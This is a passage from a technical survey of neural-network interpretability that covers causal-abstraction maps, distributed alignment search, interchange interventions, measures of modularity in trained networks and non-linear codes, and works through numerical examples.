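*Parasite Features* also contains a theorem about when this can happen. If one direction separates the inputs into two groups, another can steer the output, and the differences within each group are small enough, then some invertible linear map makes these unrelated directions behave as one variable. The map may have to magnify the difference between the groups to carry a state across the threshold that changes the output. It magnifies the differences within each group by the same factor, so if these started out too large, they could carry a state across by accident. The paper proves a similar result for rotations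 under stricter assumptions.

The problem also arises in ordinary examples. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and a published benchmark had proposed that language models plausibly use a similar variable when they add. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B using a map slightly more flexible than a rotation, and altering it changed the tens digit as predicted. But when they deleted the two dimensions where they had found it, the model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. They admit that this isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component.

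One reply in an earlier debate about similar illusions was that there is nothing inherently wrong with an intervention that works through directions that normally have no effect on the network's behaviour. This is fair if the aim is to control the network, but it is a poor defence of a claim about what the network represents, because the network doesn't use a state that makes no difference in normal operation.

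Comparing two directions can at least reveal a parasite. *Parasite Features* reports that in a real case of number agreement, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects lined up with the direction that changed the verb, whereas in the parasitic cases the two were at right angles. A linear map combined with a check like this is therefore more trustworthy than a linear map alone.

One could also limit how far a map may stretch the state space. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) includes such a limit in its definition of a representation, which uses only linear maps that never lengthen a vector. This would block constructions that depend on magnifying a small difference, but not the example with g and s, which needs only a rotation.

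Another option is to allow more complex maps but penalize their complexity. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers who train small "probe" models to read information out of networks argued for years about how complex a probe should be, without reaching agreement. They see no principled way to weigh a map's simplicity against its accuracy. Extreme cases are still easy to judge, such as a map that has to store all the algorithm's answers, which makes it more complex than the algorithm it is supposed to reveal.

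### Natural vehicles and independent contents

Some philosophers would restrict the vehicles instead of the mathematics, counting a mapping only if it picks out reasonably natural states of the system. Geiger and colleagues associate this approach with Peter Godfrey-Smith. The coordinates in the proof of Sutter's theorem would surely fail this test, since they are only serial numbers for inputs, and M* would probably fail it too.

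It is hard to say what makes a state natural. Neurons are natural if anything in a network is, but a rule that allowed only neurons would bring back constructive abstraction. If the rule also allowed directions, the parasitic direction for gender and number would qualify. We could instead define a natural state as one that later parts of the network respond to as a unit. This definition is more promising and would exclude the parasitic direction, but it replaces a claim about naturalness with a claim about how the network uses the state.

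Others would start with content. Jerry Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation" expresses the view that a system carries out a computation only if its states already have the right meanings. If an independent theory specified which states of a network mean "the last two match", it would rule out most of the unwanted mappings. But the theory couldn't rely only on the causal role of those states, because the mapping assigns them that role. Knowing what the inputs and outputs mean isn't enough either, because those meanings are the same under M and M*.

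A theory that bases content on what training selected for could avoid this circularity, but training on a single score gives meaning more readily to a network's output than to its intermediate states. An independent theory of content would solve the problem only if it could assign content to those intermediate states, and existing theories are most convincing when they assign content to whole systems.

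### Real mappings that explain little

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion but deny that it is a disaster. If a mapping gives complete control over a network in the algorithm's terms, they are willing to say the network implements the algorithm. They also treat the proof as a method for gaining that control. But they don't think every true claim of this kind explains much.

In their view, a good explanation, unlike an idle one, predicts behaviour that nobody has yet observed. Suppose a child learns the same-or-different task with shapes and faces. If the child uses M, then B2 stands for "the last two are the same" in general, so a child who can tell an upward arrow from a downward one should manage the task with arrows immediately. If the child fails, then either B2 was never there or its content was narrower than it seemed.

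A mapping built like the one in the proof makes no such prediction, because its table has no entries for inputs outside the original list. Sutter and colleagues agree that their theorem guarantees nothing about unseen inputs, and they compare the construction to extreme overfitting. Some of the maps they trained, however, worked on new examples. Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle changed versions of a task, such as a price comparison in a different currency.

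One problem with this position is that many algorithms can fit one network, so the network has a great many representations in the thin sense, and only our interest in prediction makes a few of them worth mentioning. Harvey similarly thought that representations are easy to find once an observer has chosen how to divide the network. The position also can't always decide between competing interpretations. Sutter and colleagues summarise 2025 work by Méloux and others, which found that several algorithms can fit the same network and that one algorithm can fit several different parts of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that more than one map between a network and an algorithm can be valid, even when both are fixed. If two such maps predict new behaviour equally well, Geiger and colleagues' standard gives no reason to say that the variable is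 in one place rather than the other.

That would be a problem for the view that every representation must have a definite location. It matters less if the two maps agree on what the network represents and differ only on where it is represented. For example, the prediction about arrows depends on whether the network has a general variable for sameness. An experimenter can test that prediction without deciding which neurons hold the variable.

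## Measurements of modularity in trained networks

Harvey's and Wheeler's arguments matter in practice only if many trained networks lack clear modules. Several research groups have looked for modules, and their answers depend heavily on whether they looked among weights, neurons or directions in state space.

### Two early tests

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules among a network's weights. They compare units to wires and treat the weights as doing the computing, so two processes can share a unit without sharing any weights. They start with a trained network and freeze its weights. For a chosen sub-task, they then train a "mask" that marks each weight as kept or deleted. Training favours masks that keep few weights while the network still performs the sub-task well, so the remaining weights should be the ones the sub-task needs.

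In one experiment, a network received four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and had to output the last two digits of *a* + *b* and of *c* + *d*. It learned addition separately for each sum instead of learning it once and using it for both. A feedforward network using only the weights that the mask kept for the first sum always got that sum right, but got the second right 1% of the time, no better than guessing. Using only the remaining weights, it got the first sum right 20% of the time and the second 94% of the time. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, separated the two sums more cleanly. Its remaining weights got the first sum right 2% of the time and the second 100% of the time.

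Csordás and colleagues conclude that typical networks specialise but don't reuse what they have learned. In their experiments, two tasks shared weights mainly where they shared input or output units, even if the tasks were different. They suspect that reuse is hard because a network would have to bring different data to the same part in the same form, and ordinary networks use the same weights to move data and to transform it.

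Choosing which weights to keep is a kind of training, so a mask might create a working sub-network that the original network never used as a unit. The deletion test is some evidence against this, because the network could still mostly compute one sum after the weights for the other were removed.

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for groups of neurons with strong connections inside and weak connections outside, which is close to Harvey's test for a good boundary. They treat the network as a graph in which the strength of each link is the absolute value of a weight. An algorithm divides the neurons into twelve groups, and the researchers score the division by its "normalized cut":

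n-cut = W₁/V₁ + W₂/V₂ + … + W₁₂/V₁₂

Here W₁ is the total strength of the links that leave group 1. V₁ is the sum of the link strengths at each neuron in the group, so links inside the group count twice. A lower score means better-separated groups. If the links were unrelated to the groups, about eleven-twelfths of the link strength of each of twelve equal groups would go outside the group, and the score would be about 11. Untrained fully connected networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4.

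Training usually lowered the score. But a mixture of strong and weak weights can lower it without any meaningful arrangement, so Filan and colleagues also compared each network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Small networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, typically had better-separated groups than their shuffled copies. A mid-sized image classifier usually didn't, unless its training combined dropout with pruning, which deletes weak weights. Six large image classifiers trained by other researchers all had better-separated groups than their shuffled copies.

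*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier report of this test, called such networks "modular", but "clusterable" is the safer word. The score depends only on weights, so it doesn't show what any group does. It also leaves out biases, so it counts links to a unit that a large negative bias keeps permanently off. A follow-up, *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), also uses correlations between neurons' activity, but it still groups whole neurons.

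Measures that group whole neurons can miss modules that lie along directions. If the inputs *a* and *b* each feed a separate neuron through a weight of 1, dividing the network into two groups gives an n-cut of 0, the best possible. In the two-neuron code, all four weights have a strength of 0.71, and the best division into two groups gives an n-cut of 1, the value expected if links were placed without regard to the groups. Yet a later layer can recover *a* and *b* equally well in both networks.

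### Specialised neurons in large language models

Later work has found more specialisation among neurons than the early results might suggest. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They gave each neuron a score for each task:

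score = (activation on the original problem − activation on the alternative) × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron

For each task, the researchers selected the 0.1% of neurons with the most influence. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. The researchers then gave one task's top neurons the activations they would have had on the alternative problem, and tested the model on other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Changing the language neurons had the most selective effect, lowering accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% elsewhere. The contrast was weaker for social reasoning, where accuracy fell by 7.9% within the domain and 2.0% outside it.

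These networks therefore have some modules made of neurons, at least at the scale of whole domains. But the scoring method could miss neurons that every domain needs. A neuron with the same activation on both versions of a problem scores zero, even if the model couldn't produce either answer without it. The modules are also broad, so a model could have a group of neurons for physical reasoning and still mix weight, speed and temperature within that group.

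Han and colleagues didn't find the same division in GPT-2, an older and much weaker model that couldn't do the reasoning tasks. They found a split between language and everything else, but none among the three kinds of reasoning.

### Three grades of modularity

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, distinguish the claim that no neuron is specialised from the claim that the network has no modules, which researchers often treat as the same. They define three grades of modularity. The strictest requires each function to have its own neurons. A looser grade lets the researcher rotate the axes of state space before looking for separate parts. The loosest allows invertible linear maps, with a limit on how much more they may stretch some directions than others. Small codes for two variables illustrate the difference.

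| Strictest grade that the code meets | n1 | n2 | How to recover *a* | How to recover *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons | a | b | n1 | n2 |
| Rotation | (a + b)/√2 | (a − b)/√2 | (n1 + n2)/√2 | (n1 − n2)/√2 |
| Bounded linear map | a + b | b | n1 − n2 | n2 |

No rotation separates the variables in the bottom row, because the combinations that recover them aren't at right angles.

For each grade, Saha and colleagues search for a map that transforms a layer's activations into three blocks, one for each of two functions and one for everything else. In recurrent networks, they train the map so that each function's block contains enough information for its task. They then set one of these blocks to zero at every step, convert the result back into neuron activations, let the network continue and measure its accuracy on both tasks. They are looking for a double dissociation, in which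 deleting either block harms only its own task.

Ten of their networks learned to judge either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a cue. With linear maps, the average results were:

| | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block deleted | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour block deleted | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder deleted | 72.4% | 72.0% |

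The researchers' index of dissociation is the smaller of the two intended drops minus the larger of the two unintended ones, with any negative result counted as zero. Here the intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. The index can in principle reach 1, but guessing between two answers gives 50%, so even a perfect dissociation in this task would score only about 0.37.

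Separate neurons and rotations both gave scores near zero in these networks, so only the loosest grade revealed modules. Single directions would also have been misleading. One direction predicted the motion evidence and another predicted the colour evidence, but the networks didn't depend on them, since deleting either changed accuracy by less than half a point.

Other networks learned eleven tasks at once, including responding in the direction opposite a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. For these two tasks, the level at which modules appeared depended on the units' activation function.

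| Activation function | Separate neurons | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus (always positive) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh (between −1 and 1) | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

A more thorough search for separate neurons in the tanh networks raised the score only to 0.08. In 2019, Yang and colleagues found no clear groups of specialised neurons in such networks. That finding holds up, but it isn't evidence that the networks lack modules.

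The top row of the table also shows a weakness in the search. Every rotation is a linear map, so the best linear map must score at least as high as the best rotation, but the linear map the search found scored slightly lower. Because the search missed a better map here, it may also miss modules in a network that has them.

### Flexible maps and evidence of use

Flexible maps can make almost any algorithm fit a network, so the maps themselves might have created the modules. Saha and colleagues tested this in the motion-and-colour networks. The learned maps had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers. The method should fail on pairs of tasks that share much of their computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them, and it did, with an index that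 never exceeded 0.052.

These are good controls, but the limit on stretching was sometimes loose. In image models, some learned maps stretched certain directions roughly 10,000 times as much as others. Stretching this much can make unrelated directions look connected, so the results from rotations are easier to trust.

The evidence from image and language models is also weaker because the experiments measured only which inputs were close together within each block, although the paper's abstract says that functions in these models dissociate "under subspace ablation". In the image model Swin-Base, for example, the researchers separated the content of pictures from their artistic style. Under a linear map, a picture's nearest neighbours in the style block shared its style 16 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the content block. The ratio was 7.2 with a rotation and only 1.1 with separate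 neurons. The ResNet family of image models was an exception, with little separation under any map.

Saha and colleagues separated grammar from meaning in GPT-2 XL. They scored how much better the grammar block was than the meaning block at finding a sentence with the same structure. The score was 0 with separate neurons, 0.85 with a rotation and 0.95 with a linear map. A score of 0.95 means the meaning block succeeded only 5% as often as the grammar block. This is strong evidence that the two kinds of information can be separated, but not that the model uses them separately. The researchers acknowledge that the next step is to delete a block and test the model's behaviour.

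GPT-2 XL's lack of separate neurons for grammar and meaning doesn't conflict with the specialised neurons that Han and colleagues found. They used different and much larger models, and they grouped grammar and word meaning into a single language domain. A model could have neurons specialised for language without having separate ones for grammar and meaning.

It is also unclear whether a block of directions can play the role Harvey gives to a module. In an image model, the style block is part of one layer's state, so it is more like a message than a sender or receiver. The motion block in a recurrent network is closer to a module, because it persists from step to step and the motion task depends on it. The sub-networks that Csordás and colleagues isolated are closer still, because they include the weights that perform the computation.

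### When variables get their own neurons

*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* offers a partial explanation of why some networks represent each variable with its own neurons and others don't. It considers networks that have no negative activations and must store several variables so that a linear formula can recover each one. The best network is the one that uses the least energy, measured by the squares of its activations and weights.

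Suppose *a* and *b* both range from −1 to 1 with an average of 0. A network with separate neurons can use *a* + 1 and *b* + 1, since adding 1 keeps the activations from going below zero. A mixed network can use the two-neuron code, also with a constant added to each neuron. The weight penalty is the same in both networks, so only the activations matter to the comparison.

If all four extreme combinations of *a* and *b* occur, (a + b)/√2 can be as low as −1.41, and the mixed neurons need a constant of 1.41. Now suppose that the extremes never occur together, and the only combinations are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The lowest value of (a + b)/√2 is then −0.71, so a constant of 0.71 is enough. The separate neurons still need a constant of 1. The average energy per input, adding the squares of both activations, is:

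| Combinations that occur | Correlation of *a* and *b* | Separate neurons | Mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four corners, equally often | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| All four corners, with *a* = *b* in 80% of cases | 0.6 | 4 | 6 |
| No corners, other four points equally often | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Separate neurons are still more efficient in the middle row, even though the variables are strongly correlated, because every corner occurs. Mixing is more efficient in the bottom row because the corners are missing, although the variables are uncorrelated. Which arrangement is more efficient therefore depends mainly on which combinations of values occur, rather than on whether the variables are statistically independent.

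The theorem gives an exact condition. With two variables that average zero and extend at least as far above zero as below it, the best network has separate neurons if and only if the following holds for all non-zero weights w₁ and w₂:

(min[w₁a + w₂b])² + 2w₁w₂⟨ab⟩ > (w₁ min a)² + (w₂ min b)²

Here "min" is the lowest value in the data and ⟨ab⟩ is the average of *a* times *b*. If both weights are 1, the right side is always 2, while the left side is 4 in the top row, 5.2 in the middle row and 1 in the bottom row, where the condition fails. Correlation appears in the formula, so it can matter, but having all the corners guarantees separate neurons.

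The paper also tests non-linear networks, including one trained to identify which region of an image contained a single lit pixel and the pixel's position within that region. Removing extreme combinations of these two variables from the training data made neurons mix the variables much more than introducing a similar amount of dependence while keeping those combinations. Without the limits on energy and negative activations, the network didn't separate the variables even when they were independent.

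This limits what the theory can explain about ordinary networks. In its equations, the pressure towards separate neurons comes entirely from a penalty on activity, and Han and colleagues point out that language models are trained without one. They suggest that specialised neurons may instead prevent different computations from interfering with each other, though they didn't test this. The constraint against negative activations may be more widely relevant. It is consistent with the difference between softplus and tanh networks, since only softplus keeps activations positive.

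Johnston and Fusi report in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks* that neurons specialised only when the network began with a particular arrangement of its states. Other networks specialised at the level of the whole population of neurons. Both kinds learned new tasks quickly and could handle new stimuli without further training, so these abilities didn't depend on specialised neurons.

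The range theorem gives the conditions under which a network's separate parts line up with neurons. It doesn't give the conditions under which a network lacks modules altogether, because its set-up requires that a linear formula can recover every variable. Even its mixed networks therefore keep the variables separable by a linear map.

### Measuring the information that parts share

Some researchers have proposed defining modularity by information instead of connections. A network is then modular if it divides into parts that exchange much less information with each other than arbitrary parts would. This definition fits the idea that modules interact through limited channels, but the amount of information one part passes to another is hard to measure.

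The obvious measure, mutual information, doesn't show whether one part of a network sends anything to another. It measures how much knowing one part's state reduces uncertainty about the other's. Suppose an input A is 0 or 1 equally often. In one network, B and C both copy A and have no connection to each other. In another, B copies A and C copies B. The mutual information between B and C is one bit in both networks, although B sends something to C only in the second. Subtracting what A explains doesn't help, because A determines both B and C, so the result is zero in both networks.

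An intervention can tell the two networks apart. If an experimenter sets B to 0 or 1 at random, C follows B in the second network but not in the first. One proposed measure is

I(B → C) = Σ P(b) P(c | do(b)) log₂[P(c | do(b)) / P(c)]

where do(b) means that the experimenter sets B to the value b, P(c) is how often C takes the value c overall, and the sum covers all values of B and C. This gives zero bits for the first network and one bit for the second.

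However, the measure can be zero even when control is complete. In the four-input circuit M from the previous section, the output C is 1 if B1 and B2 match. If all inputs are equally common, B2 is 1 half the time, so C is 1 half the time whether the experimenter sets B1 to 0 or 1. The measure therefore gives zero bits from B1 to C, although flipping B1 always flips C. Calculating the information separately for each input and then averaging would fix this case, giving one bit.

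The result also depends on which values the experimenter gives B and how often. It isn't obvious how to apply the measure when two parts span several layers and send information both ways. Small parts exchange little information because they are small, so a fair comparison has to correct for size. Even 100 neurons can be divided into two groups in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways, too many to check. The measure's proposers came to doubt that neurons were the right units to divide, and considered using subspaces instead.

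### How much a failed search can establish

The tanh networks illustrate that a failed search supports only the weakest reading of "no identifiable modules", which is that nobody has found any yet. The successful searches also don't establish how common modular networks are, because researchers mostly looked for functions they had reason to think were separable.

There is some evidence that a network can be divided in many ways, with little reason to prefer one. Testing this requires comparing different divisions of the same network. Filan and colleagues found that their clustering was less stable in large image classifiers. They thought this was probably because of the networks' size, but it would also happen if many divisions were about equally good. In the motion-and-colour networks, blocks of about 15 dimensions separated the tasks roughly as well as blocks of 50, so these networks seem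 to have a part for motion, but without a sharp boundary.

None of the searches can show that a network has no modules under any description, because each considers only certain kinds of description. Within its limits, the range theorem does more, ruling out a full set of single-variable neurons in some optimal networks. For linear maps, the nearest thing to evidence that modules are absent is that Saha and colleagues failed to separate tasks that share a computation. But a network that uses one mechanism to compare stimuli in both tasks would fail their test because the tasks share a module.

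## Intervention experiments on distributed states

Deleting a block of directions, as Saha and colleagues did, can show that a task depends on the block, but it reveals less about what the block represents, because a network missing part of its state can fail for many reasons. An interchange intervention is a sharper test. The experimenter replaces part of the state with its value on another input and uses an algorithm to predict what the network should then output.

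### A swap in the two-neuron code

Suppose the two neurons carry *a* = 3 and *b* = 1 on one input, the base, and *a* = 5 and *b* = 2 on another, the source. An experimenter wants to replace the base's *a* with the source's and leave *b* unchanged, so the result should be *a* = 5 and *b* = 1.

| Copied from the source | n1 | n2 | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.83 | 1.41 | 3 | 1 |
| First neuron | 4.95 | 1.41 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
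| Second neuron | 2.83 | 2.12 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Both neurons | 4.95 | 2.12 | 5 | 2 |
| Direction for *a* | 4.24 | 2.83 | 5 | 1 |

Copying the first neuron gives 4.5 and 2.5, which are neither input's values. Copying both neurons transfers both *a* and *b*, so the network behaves as it does on the source input. This would happen in any network, so we learn nothing about this one from it.

Only the last swap works. The experimenter calculates *a* and *b* from the neurons, replaces *a* with 5, and converts the result back into activations. This changes both neurons, even though *b* stays the same. The second neuron is now at 2.83, higher than on either input.

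### Distributed alignment search

In a trained network, nobody knows the right directions in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a way to learn them, called distributed alignment search. It looks for an invertible function that re-describes a layer's activations as several groups of coordinates. As *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains, each of the algorithm's variables gets one group, and an extra group takes up activity that makes no difference to behaviour. In the original version, the function is a rotation. The search runs as follows:

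1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer, and the number of coordinates for each variable.
2. The researcher picks a base and a source input, and runs the algorithm on the base with one variable set to its value on the source. The result is the target answer.
3. The network processes both inputs up to the chosen layer. The researcher rotates the two states, copies the variable's coordinates from source to base, rotates back, and lets the later layers finish.
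4. A training procedure adjusts the rotation slightly to make the target answer more likely. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. After many such pairs, the researcher tests the rotation on pairs that the search didn't use.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the network gives the target answer. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable indicates that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. In practice, researchers test only a sample of these.

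In the two-neuron code, a rotation has only one number to adjust, the angle between the candidate direction and the true direction for *a*. Here is the swap from above at four angles.

| Angle from the true direction | a after the swap | b after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 45° (the first neuron) | 4.50 | 2.50 |
| 20° | 5.09 | 1.76 |
| 10° | 5.11 | 1.37 |
| 0° | 5.00 | 1.00 |

However, the search uses only the network's output, which may be much coarser than *a* and *b*. If the output is whether a robot brakes within 1 metre of a wall, a distance of 5.11 metres has the same effect as 5. A direction that is 10 degrees off could therefore pass many tests, including this one. High accuracy shows that a direction controls the output in the right way, but not that it is exactly the direction the network uses.

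In the first step, the researcher also has to guess how many coordinates a variable needs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, replaced the guess with a "mask" that the search learns along with the rotation. The mask has a number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate, which sets how much of the source's value to copy. A coordinate with a base value of 3, a source value of 5 and a mask value of 0.5 would become 4. The search time then depends only on the number of variables, instead of on that number multiplied by the number of dimensions.

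### What the search found in the same-or-different network

Researchers who trained a network on the same-or-different task found no sets of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables, but they did find the variables after a rotation (see the section on theorems). The 2023 paper reports perfect alignments for variables that record whether two things are equal and for variables that record lexical entailment, or whether one word implies another, as "puppy" implies "dog".

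The researchers found that the directions for entailment contained smaller parts that encoded the identities of the individual words, but they couldn't break the directions for equality down into representations of the objects in the pair.

Perfect accuracy couldn't reveal whether the directions carry the relation or both words. Suppose the base is "puppy, dog", for which the answer is yes, and the source is "oak, dog", for which it is no. Copying the directions from the source into the base changes the answer to no if they carry the relation, but also if they carry both words, because the network then works with "oak" and "dog".

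To distinguish the two possibilities, an experimenter can copy only the part that seems to carry the first word. Suppose the source is now "oak, tree", for which the answer is yes. If copying transfers only the relation, the answer should not change, because both pairs have the same relation. But if the network takes "oak" from the source and keeps "dog" from the base, the answer should become no.

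The equality result is the stronger evidence for a distributed representation. The directions encode a relation between two objects without containing separate parts for the objects, and changing the directions changes the answer as the algorithm predicts.

Sutter and colleagues later repeated the experiment, using a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5 for each object. Their network takes four objects, or sixteen inputs, and has three middle layers of sixteen units. It classifies more than 99% of new examples correctly. Each pair matches in half of the examples, so an intervention with no effect would score about 50%.

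Choosing individual neurons generally gave the worst results. Rotations did better, but their accuracy fell substantially in the third layer. One plausible reason is that the network has largely combined the two comparisons into a final answer by then. If so, the variables exist as separate, usable states only in the earlier layers.

That conclusion depends on the type of map. When Sutter and colleagues used non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers, and the apparent boundary disappeared. The third layer may contain variables that the rotations missed, or the non-linear maps may have reconstructed the variables from leftover information.

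### Aligning networks that can't do the task

Experiments on untrained networks help decide between these explanations, because a network with random weights hasn't learned to compute anything in particular. If a map also matches such a network to the algorithm, much of the match must come from the map itself.

Sutter and colleagues tried to match the same-or-different algorithm to randomly initialised networks. With their most complex non-linear map, the best of five runs reached over 80%. As training progressed, simpler maps gradually did better. Some earlier studies with less flexible maps also found above-chance results in random networks, so the problem isn't entirely due to non-linearity.

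The second task was to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, intervening on half of the dimensions in a middle layer.

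Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with randomly initialised models of every size at 100% accuracy, although these models couldn't do the task. The two smallest models never learned the task even with full training. Sutter and colleagues could still align the algorithm with them, but less accurately after training than before. They suggest that these small models' activations end up concentrated in a few directions, which makes the information harder for a map to extract.

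The results for the largest model at different stages of training were:

| Map | Result |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, eight layers | Nearly perfect throughout, even before training |
| Non-linear, four layers | Similar, except for a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, one or two layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Linear | Nearly perfect only in the fully trained model |

This model began to do the task around step 3,000. The linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's performance, while the eight-layer map's accuracy was about the same whether or not the model could do the task.

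Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that the linear map reveals what the model really does, but say they can't justify it formally. They also found that the linear map was sometimes more accurate than the model, so the map may learn part of the task itself. Still, if a method gives the same result for a working model and a random one, that result can't be evidence that the working model has learned to represent anything. The complexity of the map needed at each stage is more informative, because it changed as the model learned.

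The results also varied between training runs. Of five versions of the largest model, one never learned the task. Another learned it, but the researchers couldn't find an alignment. They attribute this failure to the training of the map, but they hadn't adjusted its settings extensively.

### Why two papers seem to disagree about learning the maps

Geiger and colleagues describe these experiments differently. They say that Sutter and colleagues found the required interventions strikingly hard to identify, and that the interventions "could not even be learned" by multi-layered reversible networks. These networks are the same non-linear maps that reached 100% on the name task.

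Geiger and colleagues probably have a different algorithm in mind, though they don't say which. For the same-or-different task, Sutter and colleagues also tested an algorithm that copies the first object into a variable and then computes the answer directly. To match it, a map has to isolate all four numbers that describe the first object, not just whether the object matches its partner. Every type of map scored about 50%.

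By Sutter's theorem, a suitable map should exist if the network keeps all the information about its input. The researchers therefore looked for different inputs that produced identical activations. They found none among 1,280,000 inputs, and repeating the check with ten random seeds gave the same result. The information seemed to be there, but the network had compressed it:

| | Closest pair with the same answer | Closest pair with different answers |
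|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.085 | 0.17 |
| Third middle layer | 0.00033 | 0.089 |

In the input, the closest pair with different answers was twice as far apart as the closest pair with the same answer. In the third layer, the ratio was about 270. The network had almost erased differences that didn't affect the answer, so a map would have to magnify them greatly to recover the first object.

The map's accuracy never exceeded 55%, even on the 1,280,000 examples it was trained on. When it was trained on only 1,000 examples, its accuracy on those examples exceeded 99%. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the map was too small to store the complicated function their proof describes.

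Both papers are therefore right about some of the experiments. Flexible maps could be learned for algorithms whose variables would help the network do its task, and also for some random networks. At the size tested, they couldn't be learned for an algorithm that depends on details the trained network almost discards. Geiger and colleagues' remark is too broad as a summary of all the experiments.

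Failing to learn a map is also weak evidence that none can be learned. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map for the smallest random language model, its error hardly changed between steps 4,000 and 6,000, then suddenly dropped, so anyone who had stopped at step 6,000 would have reported a failure.

The compression also fits the 2023 finding that the directions for equality don't contain separate parts for the two objects. Traces of each object remain in the activations, but they are too faint to find and use with a rotation. Sutter and colleagues saw some alignment with the first-object algorithm during the first half of training, especially in the third layer, but the alignment faded in the second half. Perhaps the network starts with more detail about the objects and loses it as it learns which comparison matters.

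### Codes that need more than one direction

Using rotations makes sense only if networks store variables in linear subspaces. Most of the evidence against this assumption predates 2025, and some counterexamples depart from it more than others.

The mildest departure from a variable represented along a single direction is one that needs several directions at once, like the circle of weekdays that Engels and others found in language models in 2024. Suppose the days are equally spaced in order around the circle, with Monday at (1, 0) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). If an experimenter starts with Monday, copying both coordinates from Thursday gives Thursday, but copying only the first gives (−0.90, 0), which is inside the circle, halfway between Thursday and Friday.

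Distributed alignment search can find the plane of the circle if the researcher allows it two coordinates. A 2025 study found a similar arrangement for numbers, which language models represent along a helix. Olah and Jermyn argued in 2024 that the linear representation hypothesis never limited a concept to one dimension. In their view, it requires only that concepts combine by addition and that scaling a vector changes the concept's intensity.

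This rule about scaling fails for the small recurrent networks mentioned earlier, which store a symbol's position as an order of magnitude. Csordás and others (2024) call these "onion" codes. In a simplified version with two symbols, A and B, the symbol in first position adds 1 along its own direction, and the symbol in second position adds 0.1 along its own.

| Sequence | Amount along A | Amount along B |
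|---|---|---|
| A, A | 1.1 | 0 |
| A, B | 1 | 0.1 |
| B, A | 0.1 | 1 |
| B, B | 0 | 1.1 |

Suppose the base is "A, B" and the source is "B, A". Copying only the second symbol should give "A, A", so the amount along A has to rise from 1 to 1.1. The source has only 0.1 along A, so this change would move the state away from the source. Copying a direction from the source can only move the state towards the source or leave it where it is, so no rotation or other linear map can produce the change.

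A simple procedure can still read the code. If the amount along A is above 0.5, the first symbol is A, and the procedure subtracts 1. The second symbol is A if more than 0.05 remains. The states in which the second symbol is A therefore lie in two separate stretches of state space, around 0.1 and around 1.1. This fits Shea's idea that a vehicle can be a set of points, but not the idea that every vehicle is a direction.

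A code can look non-linear because researchers are looking for the wrong variable. In 2023, Li and others trained a language model on records of games of Othello, a board game played with black and white discs, and reported that it represented the board non-linearly. Nanda and others replied that year that the representation was linear if researchers tested whether a disc belonged to the player about to move instead of whether it was black.

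To see how both findings can hold, let *t* be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's, and let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it doesn't. A disc is black when *t* and *m* are equal, so the black cases (*t*, *m*) are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the white cases are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both pairs average to (0, 0), so no weighted sum of *t* and *m* can be high for both black cases and low for both white ones. The same activations therefore represent "mine" linearly and "black" non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite the reply among the evidence that networks store variables linearly.

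A 2021 study by White and others found that non-linear probes read sentence structure out of language models better than linear probes with the same number of parameters. The information is therefore easier to extract non-linearly, but this doesn't prove that the model uses a non-linear code, because it may use only the part that a linear probe can read. Still, Geiger and colleagues expect that researchers will have to deal with geometries more complicated than straight directions, and they cite work from 2026 on the shapes that models naturally produce.

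### The strong feature hypothesis

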